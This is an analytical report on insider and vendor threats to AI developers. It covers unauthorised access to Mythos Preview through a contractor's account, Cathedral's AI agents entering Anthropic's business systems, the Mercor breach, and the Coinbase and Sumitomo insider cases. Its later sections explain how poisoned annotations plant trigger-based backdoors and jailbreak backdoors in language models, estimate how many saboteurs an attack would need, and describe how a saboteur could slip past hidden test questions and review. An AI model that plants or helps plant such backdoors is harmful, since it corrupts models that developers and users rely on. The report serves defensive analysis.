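As far as anyone has reported, the group could send requests to Mythos Preview and read its answers, but could not copy its weights. Anthropic could therefore limit the number of requests, check its logs for what the group had done, and end the access by closing an account or moving the model. These measures would not stop a thief who had the weights, who could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. RAND's security levels concern the theft of weights, so a developer could meet a high level and still suffer an incident like this.

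Even so, Anthropic had restricted the model specifically to prevent unauthorised use. A working attack remains useful after the account that produced it has closed, and Anthropic's engineers had needed only one night to get theirs. Evaluators may also get a less restricted version of a model than customers do. In the tests Anthropic described in August, the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards. Nobody has reported which safeguards applied to the Discord group.

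Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) argues that either Anthropic had made a colossal mistake or Mythos Preview was less dangerous than the company claimed. The group's behaviour can't settle which, because even a very dangerous tool does no damage if its users only build websites with it. The post also questions the assumption that hostile intelligence agencies had not got in too. There is no public evidence that they had, but an agency can recruit or place a contractor, so a route open to hobbyists was probably open to an agency as well.

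### Whether know-how was ever the obstacle

The group reportedly used ordinary methods. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* notes that the group did not exploit a traditional software vulnerability. Guessing a web location from a known pattern requires familiarity with a company's habits, which the group's members studied as a hobby. The contractor evaluated AI models for work and was probably not a technical novice either. An AI assistant could have suggested likely locations, but the group does not seem to have needed one. It did need an account with access to the model, which came from the contractor.

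The case therefore supports the objection that access is usually scarcer than know-how. It also weakens the reply that a human partner is riskier than an AI model, because this contractor's partners were fellow enthusiasts in a chat channel who wanted the same thing and had no proceeds to divide.

Motive was probably also common. The earlier calculation assumed that one person in a thousand was willing to do serious harm, but far more people would be tempted to try out a secret model, especially among those who test AI models for a living. A check for convictions or debts would not detect curiosity, and a curious contractor may not think they are doing any harm.

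*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software security company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the companies Anthropic had chosen probably had access. If 5,000 people had access and one in a thousand was willing to share the model, we would expect five leaks. This is a good argument for a short list of partners, but a shorter list might not have prevented this leak, because the contractor's access reportedly came from evaluation work for Anthropic.

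### The separation that was missing

If Anthropic's statements are right, the segmentation between the vendor environment and the company's core systems worked, because the group did not get from one to the other. The weakness was inside the vendor environment, where an account that the contractor held for evaluating other models apparently also worked for Mythos Preview, as long as the user knew where to find the model. Keeping the location secret is a poor substitute for requiring permission, because somebody can guess or leak it.

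The obvious remedy is to give every vendor account a list of the models it may use and have the server check that list at each request. The server would then refuse an unapproved user who guessed correctly, whether the guess came from a hobbyist, a leaked document or an AI model. If the contractor's employer was evaluating Mythos Preview, which nobody has reported, the list would have to name individual people, not just companies. An approved evaluator could still submit requests for friends.

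In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Summer Fowler, a faculty member at the security advisory firm, also recommended tight segmentation of vendors, credentials that expire quickly, and logs that record which model each user touched and why. Quick expiry would have helped if the account was left over from a finished job, but a contractor with current work would have received new credentials. The logs look more useful, because an alert about an account using a model outside its assignment would not depend on what the user typed. A filter for hacking requests would have missed people who were building websites.

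### Cathedral's way in through business software

Six months later, outsiders with no account got into a different part of Anthropic. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies. In October 2026, it told Anthropic that its AI agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The Washington Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on 26 October.

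The agents exploited flaws in administrative and sales software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that, according to Cathedral, the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the software or its suppliers. Cathedral's draft presented the result as a wake-up call for every American company, because flaws in common software had exposed even one of the most advanced companies.

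Anthropic agreed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Post's story, gives the fullest version of its reply. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day and disabled the software until the supplier confirmed a fix. It also said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

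The companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. The test took place under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report flaws. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Each has a commercial reason for its version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

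Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) reports that he considers the risk of connecting outside applications to a company's systems a huge problem for everyone. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

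### Whether AI-equipped outsiders make insiders unnecessary

Cathedral's success suggests that AI may not turn contractors into serious threats, because an attacker has less reason to recruit a supplier's staff if AI agents can get in through the supplier's software within hours. Fortune (2026) drew a similar lesson from the Mythos Preview incident, arguing that the bigger problem was how quickly AI can now find and exploit flaws, which may leave defenders exposed. On this view, developers should worry more about their vendors' software than about their vendors' staff.

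| | Contractor and Discord group | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | A contractor's permission to evaluate models | None |
| Source of know-how | Members' own knowledge and leaked details | Security researchers and AI agents |
| What they reached | Use of a restricted model | Business records and staff messages |
| Time inside | About two weeks before the story broke, reportedly | Anthropic says it cut off access the same day |
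| Most relevant control | A list of permitted models for each account | Limits on what each outside application can reach |

The comparison only partly supports the rival explanation. Cathedral needed no insider to read internal messages, and an ordinary cleaner or support worker would probably have found them harder to reach than the agents did. But *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the agents succeeded where a supplier's defences were weaker, and the 12-hour figure leaves out the earlier attempts. The agents did not reach a restricted model, whereas the contractor's group reportedly did so on the first day.

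The difference in detection supports the same conclusion. Anthropic noticed some of Cathedral's activity on its own, whereas the Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview from 7 April until reporters asked about it. An intruder has to do things that no employee would do, and Anthropic can monitor for them, but a contractor with a valid account who asks a model to build a website appears to be doing normal work. The comparison is not a fair test, because Cathedral was taking part in an authorised programme and had less reason to hide than a criminal would. Cathedral also says it deliberately limited what it looked at, so a hostile intruder might have taken more before Anthropic responded.

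Cathedral had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and a co-founder had been the Pentagon's chief data officer. OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes its plans for both offensive and defensive military cyber operations. A US official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do what Cathedral did, China might not be far behind, but that description understates the company's resources and experience. The result is good evidence that AI agents can make a well-funded security team faster, but much weaker evidence about what they can do for a novice. Lindner likewise thought the main beneficiaries would be people with some technical background who used to get stuck or take too long.

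The future value of a recruited insider may depend on how quickly defenders repair their software. AI finds flaws for defenders too, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Mozilla had used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 in its Firefox browser. Each repair closes a route for outsiders but doesn't stop a contractor from misusing a valid account. If suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers find them, such an account becomes more valuable because attackers have fewer other ways in. If suppliers fall behind, outsiders will need fewer insiders to get ordinary business data, though they may still need them for systems as well defended as the ones Cathedral failed to enter.

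Attackers can also combine insiders with AI agents. Salary records and staff messages of the kind Cathedral reached would help a recruiter work out who has useful access and who might be unhappy. An insider's login would let AI agents skip the stage where Cathedral reportedly spent days without making progress.

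## Data annotators: leaked project details and poisoned training data

Mercor, the company whose leaked details reportedly helped the Discord group find Mythos Preview, pays data annotators to produce training data for AI developers. An annotator could leak details of a project or poison the data. Poisoning is the better test of whether AI turns people with partial access into serious threats, because it takes specialised knowledge that few annotators have had.

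### How annotation firms organise the work

AI developers buy much of their annotated data from outside firms such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, but changed course when AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), its chief executive puts the network at more than five million experts. About 30,000 of them work in a given week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine. That is less than 1% of the network, and the group changes as projects open and close.

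One worker, who used the pseudonym Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. An AI interviewer questioned her over her webcam, and a few weeks later Mercor offered her a job by email. She had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her own computer. She then joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. Managers called the developer "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or why. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call began 45 minutes after she signed.

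A firm like this serves many rival developers at once. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several newer developers among Mercor's customers. Model developers accounted for about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor also sells to banks and other large companies, and Foody writes that these customers draw on the same experts and evaluation methods as the AI developers. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, the company also hopes to win Chinese AI developers as customers. An annotator could work for one developer this month and its competitor the next, while the firm's managers and systems hold information about both.

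### What annotators see and write

On her first project, Katya and her colleagues wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and another worker reviewed the result. On her second project, she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Annotators can therefore see the skills a developer is working on, its standards for a good answer, and sometimes its users' private conversations.

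Keeping the client's name secret limits what one annotator can give away. Someone who leaks Katya's checklists reveals that an unnamed company wants better answers to certain questions, which is much less useful than knowing which company it is. But hundreds of people shared the channel, and any of them might recognise a product's style or hear the client's name from a careless manager. An AI model could help compare these clues, though a well-informed journalist or competitor could probably do the same.

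Annotators' work enters training in several ways. After pretraining a model on enormous amounts of text, developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, including ideal answers that annotators write for it to imitate. If annotators rank answers instead, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings, and then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A checklist can serve a similar purpose when another AI model uses it to grade answers.

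A malicious annotator's influence depends on whether they write ideal answers or grading checklists. A corrupted ideal answer is one bad example among many, but a corrupted checklist could distort the grade of every answer the developer scores with it. Most annotators would not know which of their contributions mattered most. Some of the data may never enter training, because developers also use annotators' work to test finished models.

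### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, outside hackers stole data from the vendor Mercor. The theft showed how much information such a vendor holds, though nobody has reported that an annotator or any other insider took part.

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in the library, which developers typically download millions of times a day. The code collected passwords and access keys from the systems that installed it. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the workers whose data the hackers took, states that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and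 downloaded data.

Lapsus$, the group that had reached Okta through a vendor in 2022, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents claimants, describes a lawsuit that cites public reports of a similar total: about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidates' records. These figures seem to come from the hackers' claims, so they do little to confirm the four-terabyte total.

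AI developers' main concern is whether the hackers got details of their projects. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that they took customers' datasets and information about secret projects. After an investigation with outside specialists, Mercor (2026) announced in June that the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers use their own platforms for the work. It also described the affected workers as a very limited subset of nearly five million. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action over more than 40,000 people, which could be consistent with Mercor's description because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

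Keeping annotation work on a developer's own platform should protect it from a breach at the vendor, but Mercor's monitoring software may have copied some of that work to Mercor. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, the claimants allege that the breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers. If the software took screenshots while people were annotating, they would show the customer's instructions and examples, no matter where the customer stored the originals. Mercor denies wrongdoing, and no published account establishes what the screenshots contained. A firm that records its workers' screens to deter insiders also collects its customers' secrets, so it needs to protect the recordings as carefully as the projects themselves.

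After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web. Mercor wrote in June that all the frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, had increased their work with it. But *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, and 茄子 reported that month that Meta had not resumed work. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was 70% higher than a year earlier, so most customers evidently stayed. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice its value before the breach.

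Mercor could have stopped the intruder most directly by checking new versions of outside software before installing them. Better vetting of annotators would have made no difference. Mercor has since audited the outside software it depends on and begun changing its access keys regularly. A developer could have reduced its own losses by giving each vendor only part of a project and withholding information that annotators did not need, such as the naming pattern that reportedly helped the Discord group.

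### A leak that needed no technical skill

In September 2025, the annotation firm Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management. Scale alleged that Ling downloaded more than 100 documents about customer strategy and other confidential matters to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025).

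If the allegations are true, Ling had legitimate access to the documents, knew which ones a rival would value and could copy them with an ordinary file-sharing service, so he didn't need technical help from AI. The most relevant controls would have been a block on uploads to personal accounts and an alert when one person downloaded an unusual number of customer files. Ling was a manager who dealt with customers, and he allegedly took far more than an annotator like Katya could see. The staff who run an annotation firm's projects are probably a greater leak risk than the much larger number of annotators.

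### How poisoned examples change a model

If a rare phrase appears in a few training examples and the same unusual behaviour always follows it, a model can learn to connect the two with little change to its other behaviour. Researchers call the phrase a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor. The model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger, so it can pass all the usual tests.

A backdoor might make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, or produce nonsense whenever a certain name comes up. Poisoning can also work without a trigger, for instance by making a model generally more favourable to a company or government. But a developer is more likely to notice a change that affects many ordinary answers.

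Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment used 0.1%. Modern models train on so much text that one annotator could not control that share. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study below.

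### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters). Larger models received proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random and ran each set-up three times.

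The team deliberately chose a simple behaviour, in which the model had to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training for every size of model, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

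An annotator would have little opportunity to poison pretraining data, because developers collect most of it from the public web. The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to an annotator's position. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model anyone can download, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The team found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which it trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

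These results fall well short of a successful attack on a commercial product. The models were small by today's standards, and producing gibberish is much simpler than inserting a subtle flaw into code. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In a further experiment, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and continued training on clean data gradually weakened this behaviour. An annotator's work also has to pass a reviewer and the developer's filters, whereas the researchers chose the poisoned examples and put them straight into the training data. They note that poisoned data might enter through contractors, but that the practicality of such an attack is less well studied.

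Other studies support parts of the result. Souly and colleagues cite 2023 work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give a language model a negative association with chosen words, and 2024 work that found larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. Earlier studies of whether backdoors survive further training are inconclusive. A few hundred examples is therefore a reasonable rough guide to how many an attacker might need to implant a simple behaviour, but not a threshold that applies to every model.

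### Poisoned rankings

An annotator who only ranks answers has a harder time poisoning a model. In *Universal jailbreak backdoors from poisoned human feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied an annotator who puts a trigger in some prompts and then prefers the more harmful answer, so that the model learns to obey any harmful request containing the trigger. Corrupting about 0.5% of the rankings was enough to mislead the reward model. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to corrupt about 5% for the behaviour to carry over reliably to the main model.

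The difference arises because rankings influence the main model only indirectly. The annotator gives it no harmful answers to imitate, so during training it has to produce such answers by itself and receive high scores for them often enough that it learns to keep producing them.

Newer work makes this result less reassuring. *PoisonBench*, a 2024 set of tests by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, found that attacks were also feasible against direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the main model on rankings without a separate reward model. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies often reported the percentage of poisoned data without varying the amount of clean data. The attack might therefore need a fixed number of poisoned rankings, which happened to make up 5% of one dataset. If so, an attacker could succeed by poisoning a smaller share of a larger project. Souly and colleagues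 did not test rankings, so this is only a possibility.

### How much of a project one annotator would have to control

These results make it possible to estimate whether an annotator could poison a model alone. If everyone on a project does an equal amount of work and a saboteur corrupts all of theirs, the number of saboteurs needed is:

- for a fixed number of examples: examples needed × annotators on the project ÷ examples in the project
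- for a fixed share of the data: share needed × annotators on the project

Suppose a project has 300 annotators, which fits the "hundreds" in Katya's channel. The project sizes below are invented, and the calculation uses the 250 documents from the pretraining experiment as a rough figure for written examples.

| Type of data | Amount to corrupt | Project size | One annotator's output | Saboteurs needed |
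|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples | 250 (2.5%) | 10,000 | 33 | 8 |
| Written examples | 250 (0.25%) | 100,000 | 333 | 1 |
| Rankings | 500 (5%) | 10,000 | 33 | 15 |
| Rankings | 5,000 (5%) | 100,000 | 333 | 15 |

Sabotage is easier in a larger project for an annotator who writes examples, because each person writes more of them while the number of corrupted examples needed stays the same. In the project with 100,000 examples, one annotator could in principle carry out the attack alone by corrupting three quarters of their work, but a reviewer would have many chances to notice. If each annotator corrupted only a tenth of their work to avoid suspicion, the attack would again take eight people.

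Time is another obstacle. At three hours each, 250 tasks take 750 hours, or almost 19 full working weeks. Katya's first project ended only days after she joined. An annotator doing quick tasks on a long project has a much better opportunity than a specialist who spends hours on each answer.

The estimate leaves out people who can edit the finished dataset. A project manager or engineer at the annotation firm with that access could insert 250 examples without doing any of the tasks, perhaps after the reviewers had finished, and so could an outside intruder. Nobody has reported that the Mercor hackers altered any training data, but a customer that worried only about stolen files would not have looked for changes.

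### What AI could tell a saboteur

Researchers have published a good deal about which kinds of examples create a backdoor and roughly how many an attacker needs. An AI model can explain this work to someone who could not follow the papers, which is real uplift for a person who has never heard of backdoors. AI adds less for the specialists whom annotation firms increasingly recruit, because a patient annotator with some training in machine learning could learn as much by reading.

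AI may help a saboteur more with the labour than with the theory. It can write fluent answers on specialist subjects, which would reduce the 750 hours in the example and make the poisoned data look like competent work. A poorly qualified saboteur would once have stood out by writing poor answers, and AI weakens that safeguard. Monitoring software on the annotator's computer might detect the use of AI, but not if the annotator used it on a second computer.

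An annotator can't learn from an AI model whether the developer will use the poisoned examples, how it will filter them, what it will mix them with, which model it will train on them or what further training will follow. The developer keeps this information private, and even the annotation firm may not have it. The annotator also gets no feedback. If a new model appears months later with no sign of the backdoor, the annotator can't tell whether a reviewer removed the examples, later training erased their effect or the developer used them in a different model.

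If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found, this secrecy is less valuable because the attacker doesn't need to know how much clean data the developer will add. The attacker still faces other unknowns, but a leak could reveal some of them. After the Mercor breach, the security company Halborn warned that knowing how OpenAI collects training data might help attackers poison it more effectively. Stolen instructions could show what reviewers look for, but they would not reveal filters that the developer applies after the data arrives.

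In terms of the earlier calculation, AI could greatly increase the share of annotators who know how to attempt poisoning, because that share started close to zero. It does much less to increase the share with a usable path. A member of the developer's training team who knows the filters and can follow the results is far better placed to poison the data than an annotator with an excellent AI assistant.

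### Checks on annotated data

**Duplicate labelling** means giving the same item to several people and keeping the majority's answer. Suppose three annotators rank each pair of answers, the firm assigns items at random, and honest annotators always choose correctly. If a share *q* of the annotators are saboteurs who work together, the share of corrupted results is:

3*q*² × (1 − *q*) + *q*³

With 15 saboteurs among 300 annotators, *q* is 0.05 and only 0.7% of the results are corrupt, far below the 5% in the ranking experiment. Reaching 5% would take about 41 saboteurs. However, the firm has to pay for three rankings instead of one.

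Duplicate labelling protects less well where honest people often disagree. If each honest annotator picks the worse answer a quarter of the time, an item with three honest annotators ends up with the wrong label in about 16% of cases. If a saboteur replaces one of them, that rises to about 44%. Duplicate labelling should therefore work well against someone who prefers an obviously dangerous answer, and poorly against someone who quietly favours one political view or product. It also can't be applied directly to written work, because two experts asked for an ideal answer will write different ones. A reviewer has to read each answer instead, and may not recognise a trigger that looks like an ordinary phrase.

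**Statistical checks** look for annotators whose work differs from everyone else's. A firm can hide questions with known answers among the tasks, or measure how often a person disagrees with colleagues. These methods catch people who are careless or click at random, but they are less effective against a saboteur who does honest work most of the time. In the project with 100,000 examples, if 5% of the tasks were hidden tests, each annotator would see about 17 of them and could answer every one correctly while corrupting other work. A firm can also search for phrases that one person repeats and nobody else uses, but specialists have good reasons to use unusual terms, so a reviewer would have to check many false alarms.

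Limiting how many examples any one person can contribute restricts the number of poisoned examples more directly. If each person can have at most 50 examples in the final dataset, inserting 250 poisoned ones would take at least five people. The limit has to apply across all of a person's projects and accounts, and across annotation firms if the developer combines their data. It is also hard to apply when only a handful of people have the expertise a project needs.

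**Quarantine** keeps outside data away from a developer's main systems until it has passed inspection. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers, proposes it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level. The draft would require developers to hold all external data in an isolated area until it has passed both automated screening and human review. The task force compares such data to hardware components, which can also arrive already compromised.

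Isolation gives inspectors time, but it does not help them recognise a poisoned example. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they list reliable detection as an open question. Human review is also slow. At five minutes per example, one person would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to review 100,000 examples. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to check only a sample, and a random sample of 1% would on average include only two or three of the 250 poisoned examples.

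Developers can also examine the trained model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so passing them is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, but further training on data from a trusted source may weaken a backdoor if there is one. Souly and colleagues argue that the defender has an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the developer inspects the data and the model. To use that advantage, a developer needs a record of who wrote each example. Investigators who find a suspicious example can then check everything else the same person submitted, including work used in earlier models.

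## Support agents and a bank guard recruited by criminals

Before AI, an insider without technical skill could work with someone who had it. Criminals bribed customer-support agents to copy the records of Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, in a scheme the company disclosed in May 2025. In 2004 a gang used a security guard to get into the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. In both cases the insiders provided access and outsiders did most of the remaining work. Neither company develops AI, but AI developers also depend on guards and outsourced support agents. The cases show what an AI model would have to provide to replace the outsiders.

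### The support agents at Coinbase

Some of Coinbase's overseas support agents worked for TaskUs, a Texas company that handles customer support for technology firms. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), criminals offered agents cash to copy data from the support tools. The criminals wanted a list of customers to contact while posing as Coinbase, to trick them into handing over their cryptocurrency. Weiss and Roberts (2025) describe the criminals as a loose network of young English-speaking hackers.

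The agents could see customers' names, addresses, phone numbers, images of passports and driving licences, account balances, past transactions and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. They could not see passwords or move anyone's money, but the criminals could get round this by persuading customers to move the money themselves. A caller who knows a customer's balance and recent transactions is easy to mistake for a Coinbase employee.

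Copying the data took no technical skill. Fortune (2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs that accuses an employee in Indore, India, of stealing customer data starting in September 2024. BeInCrypto adds that she allegedly photographed customer records, up to 200 times a day, and sold the pictures for about $200 each. When TaskUs discovered the theft in early January 2025, her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers.

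These claims come from lawyers seeking damages, and $200 looks too high to be the price of every picture, because 200 pictures a day would have earned her $40,000. But the bribes did not need to be nearly that large. Molly White, who covers the cryptocurrency industry in her newsletter, notes reports that the agents earned less than $5,000 a year. At $200 each, 25 pictures would have matched a year's pay. Even if Coinbase had insisted on tripling the agents' wages, 75 pictures would have matched a year's pay, and taking them would have filled less than half a day at the alleged pace.

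It is unclear how many agents took part. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*, TaskUs said it had identified two, and that the criminals who recruited them had also targeted other companies serving the same client. Weiss and Roberts report that 226 staff lost their jobs. If the criminals could have approached only those 226, two corrupt agents would be almost 1% of them, about nine times the one in a thousand assumed in the earlier calculation. The usual share is probably lower, since a theft is known to have happened at this site, but the share of people willing to do harm depends on what someone offers them.

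Coinbase's entry in Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* lists 69,461 people affected. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. By the end of the year it had paid $311.2 million in reimbursements and direct legal costs, according to the annual report reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). That is about $4,480 per person affected, although many of them presumably lost nothing. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and offered the same amount as a reward for information about the criminals.

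Police in India arrested a former Coinbase support agent in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). A year later, US prosecutors charged a 21-year-old man with stealing more than $6 million from over 50 of the company's customers by posing as Coinbase support. InternetUA's *У США заарештували шахрая, який викрав понад $6 млн у клієнтів Coinbase* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the case, mentions no link to the bribed agents.

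Support agents have to see a customer's record to help that customer, so Coinbase could not have withdrawn their access entirely. It could have let them open a record only while the customer had a request waiting, which would have made it much harder to take 200 photographs a day. Blocking USB drives or uploads would not have stopped this, because the agent allegedly took the photographs with a phone.

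### The guard at Sumitomo Mitsui

Kevin O'Donoghue, the bank's security supervisor, repeatedly let in the men who installed software that recorded typing. When other workers asked about them, he said they had come for a card game. The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009), based on an interview with Marc Kirby, the detective who led the investigation, describes the software as commercial and notes that early reports had wrongly mentioned special hardware. In RAND's summary of this case, attackers disguised as janitors installed recording devices, which differs from what the police found.

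The two men, Jan Van Osselaer and Gilles Poelvoorde, first visited in September 2004. iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist* explains that their software stored its recordings on the bank's own computers and sent nothing out through the firewall, so the bank's security systems had no unusual traffic to detect. The men returned a few weeks later, collected the usernames and passwords, and over a weekend tried to send £229 million to accounts abroad.

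They failed because they filled in the transfer form incorrectly. The Register reports a mistake in one field for Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SecurityInfoWatch's *Inside the workings of a failed high-tech bank heist* attributes the failure to passwords entered in the wrong fields. According to iTnews, the bank then received a message asking someone to confirm the payment, and nobody did. The bank credited its systems and controls. That may be fair, since the request for confirmation was a control, but the men might have got past it if they had known how to complete the form.

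O'Donoghue turned down the sensitivity of the motion-activated cameras but forgot two or three, which filmed him with the men. According to Ando's *The big heist that came so close*, colleagues had also wondered why he was asking about extra access badges. O'Donoghue told the police that the gang had threatened his family, although the footage showed him laughing with the two men. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to four years and four months in prison. Poelvoorde got four years and Van Osselaer three and a half. Hugh Rodley, who organised the overseas accounts and the collection of the money, got eight years, and David Nash, who fronted many of the accounts, got three.

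The technical partners were less exceptional than the sum suggests. Van Osselaer worked in a computer shop and had no criminal record, and anyone could have bought the software. Many hobbyists in 2004 could easily have installed it on an unattended computer. Nobody in the gang knew how a bank clerk completes an international transfer. A current AI model could probably have explained most of the form from a photograph, so it might have corrected the mistake that defeated them.

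The bank later required staff to log in with one-time passwords and fingerprints, and it connected its building-entry system to its computer logins. A one-time password is useless to someone who collects it weeks later, whether an expert installed the recorder or a guard did so with advice from a chatbot.

### What an AI model could replace

The two cases allow a more precise version of the argument that AI makes people with partial access dangerous. A plot that used to need one person with access and another with skill may now need only the person with access. This holds only if skill was all the insider needed from the outsider, and in these cases the outsiders contributed a good deal more than skill.

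| Contribution | Coinbase | Sumitomo Mitsui | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Almost none needed to copy the data | Recording passwords and using them | Mostly |
| Carrying out the fraud | Deceiving customers | Completing the bank transfers | Mostly |
| Equipment | An ordinary phone | Commercial software | Software yes, hardware no |
| Payment to the insider | Cash | Not reported | No |
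| A buyer | The hackers | None needed | No |
| A way to cash out | Digital wallets and laundering | Foreign accounts, front companies and people to collect the money | Advice and documents, but no accounts or people |

Equipment matters least, because both insiders could have bought what they needed. Having a way to cash out matters much more, and the two cases differ in that respect.

With help from AI, a dishonest support agent could now do much of the Coinbase hackers' work. The man charged in December 2026 and his associates allegedly used emails, text messages, automated calls and fake websites, all of which an AI model can help produce in fluent English. The alleged proceeds average about $120,000 per victim, compared with the $200 that the TaskUs employee allegedly got for a picture. An agent who worked alone could keep everything, and would need digital wallets instead of a network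 of bank accounts. But the agent would also carry all the risk, and an inexperienced thief might well get caught laundering the money, because companies like Coinbase label and trace stolen funds.

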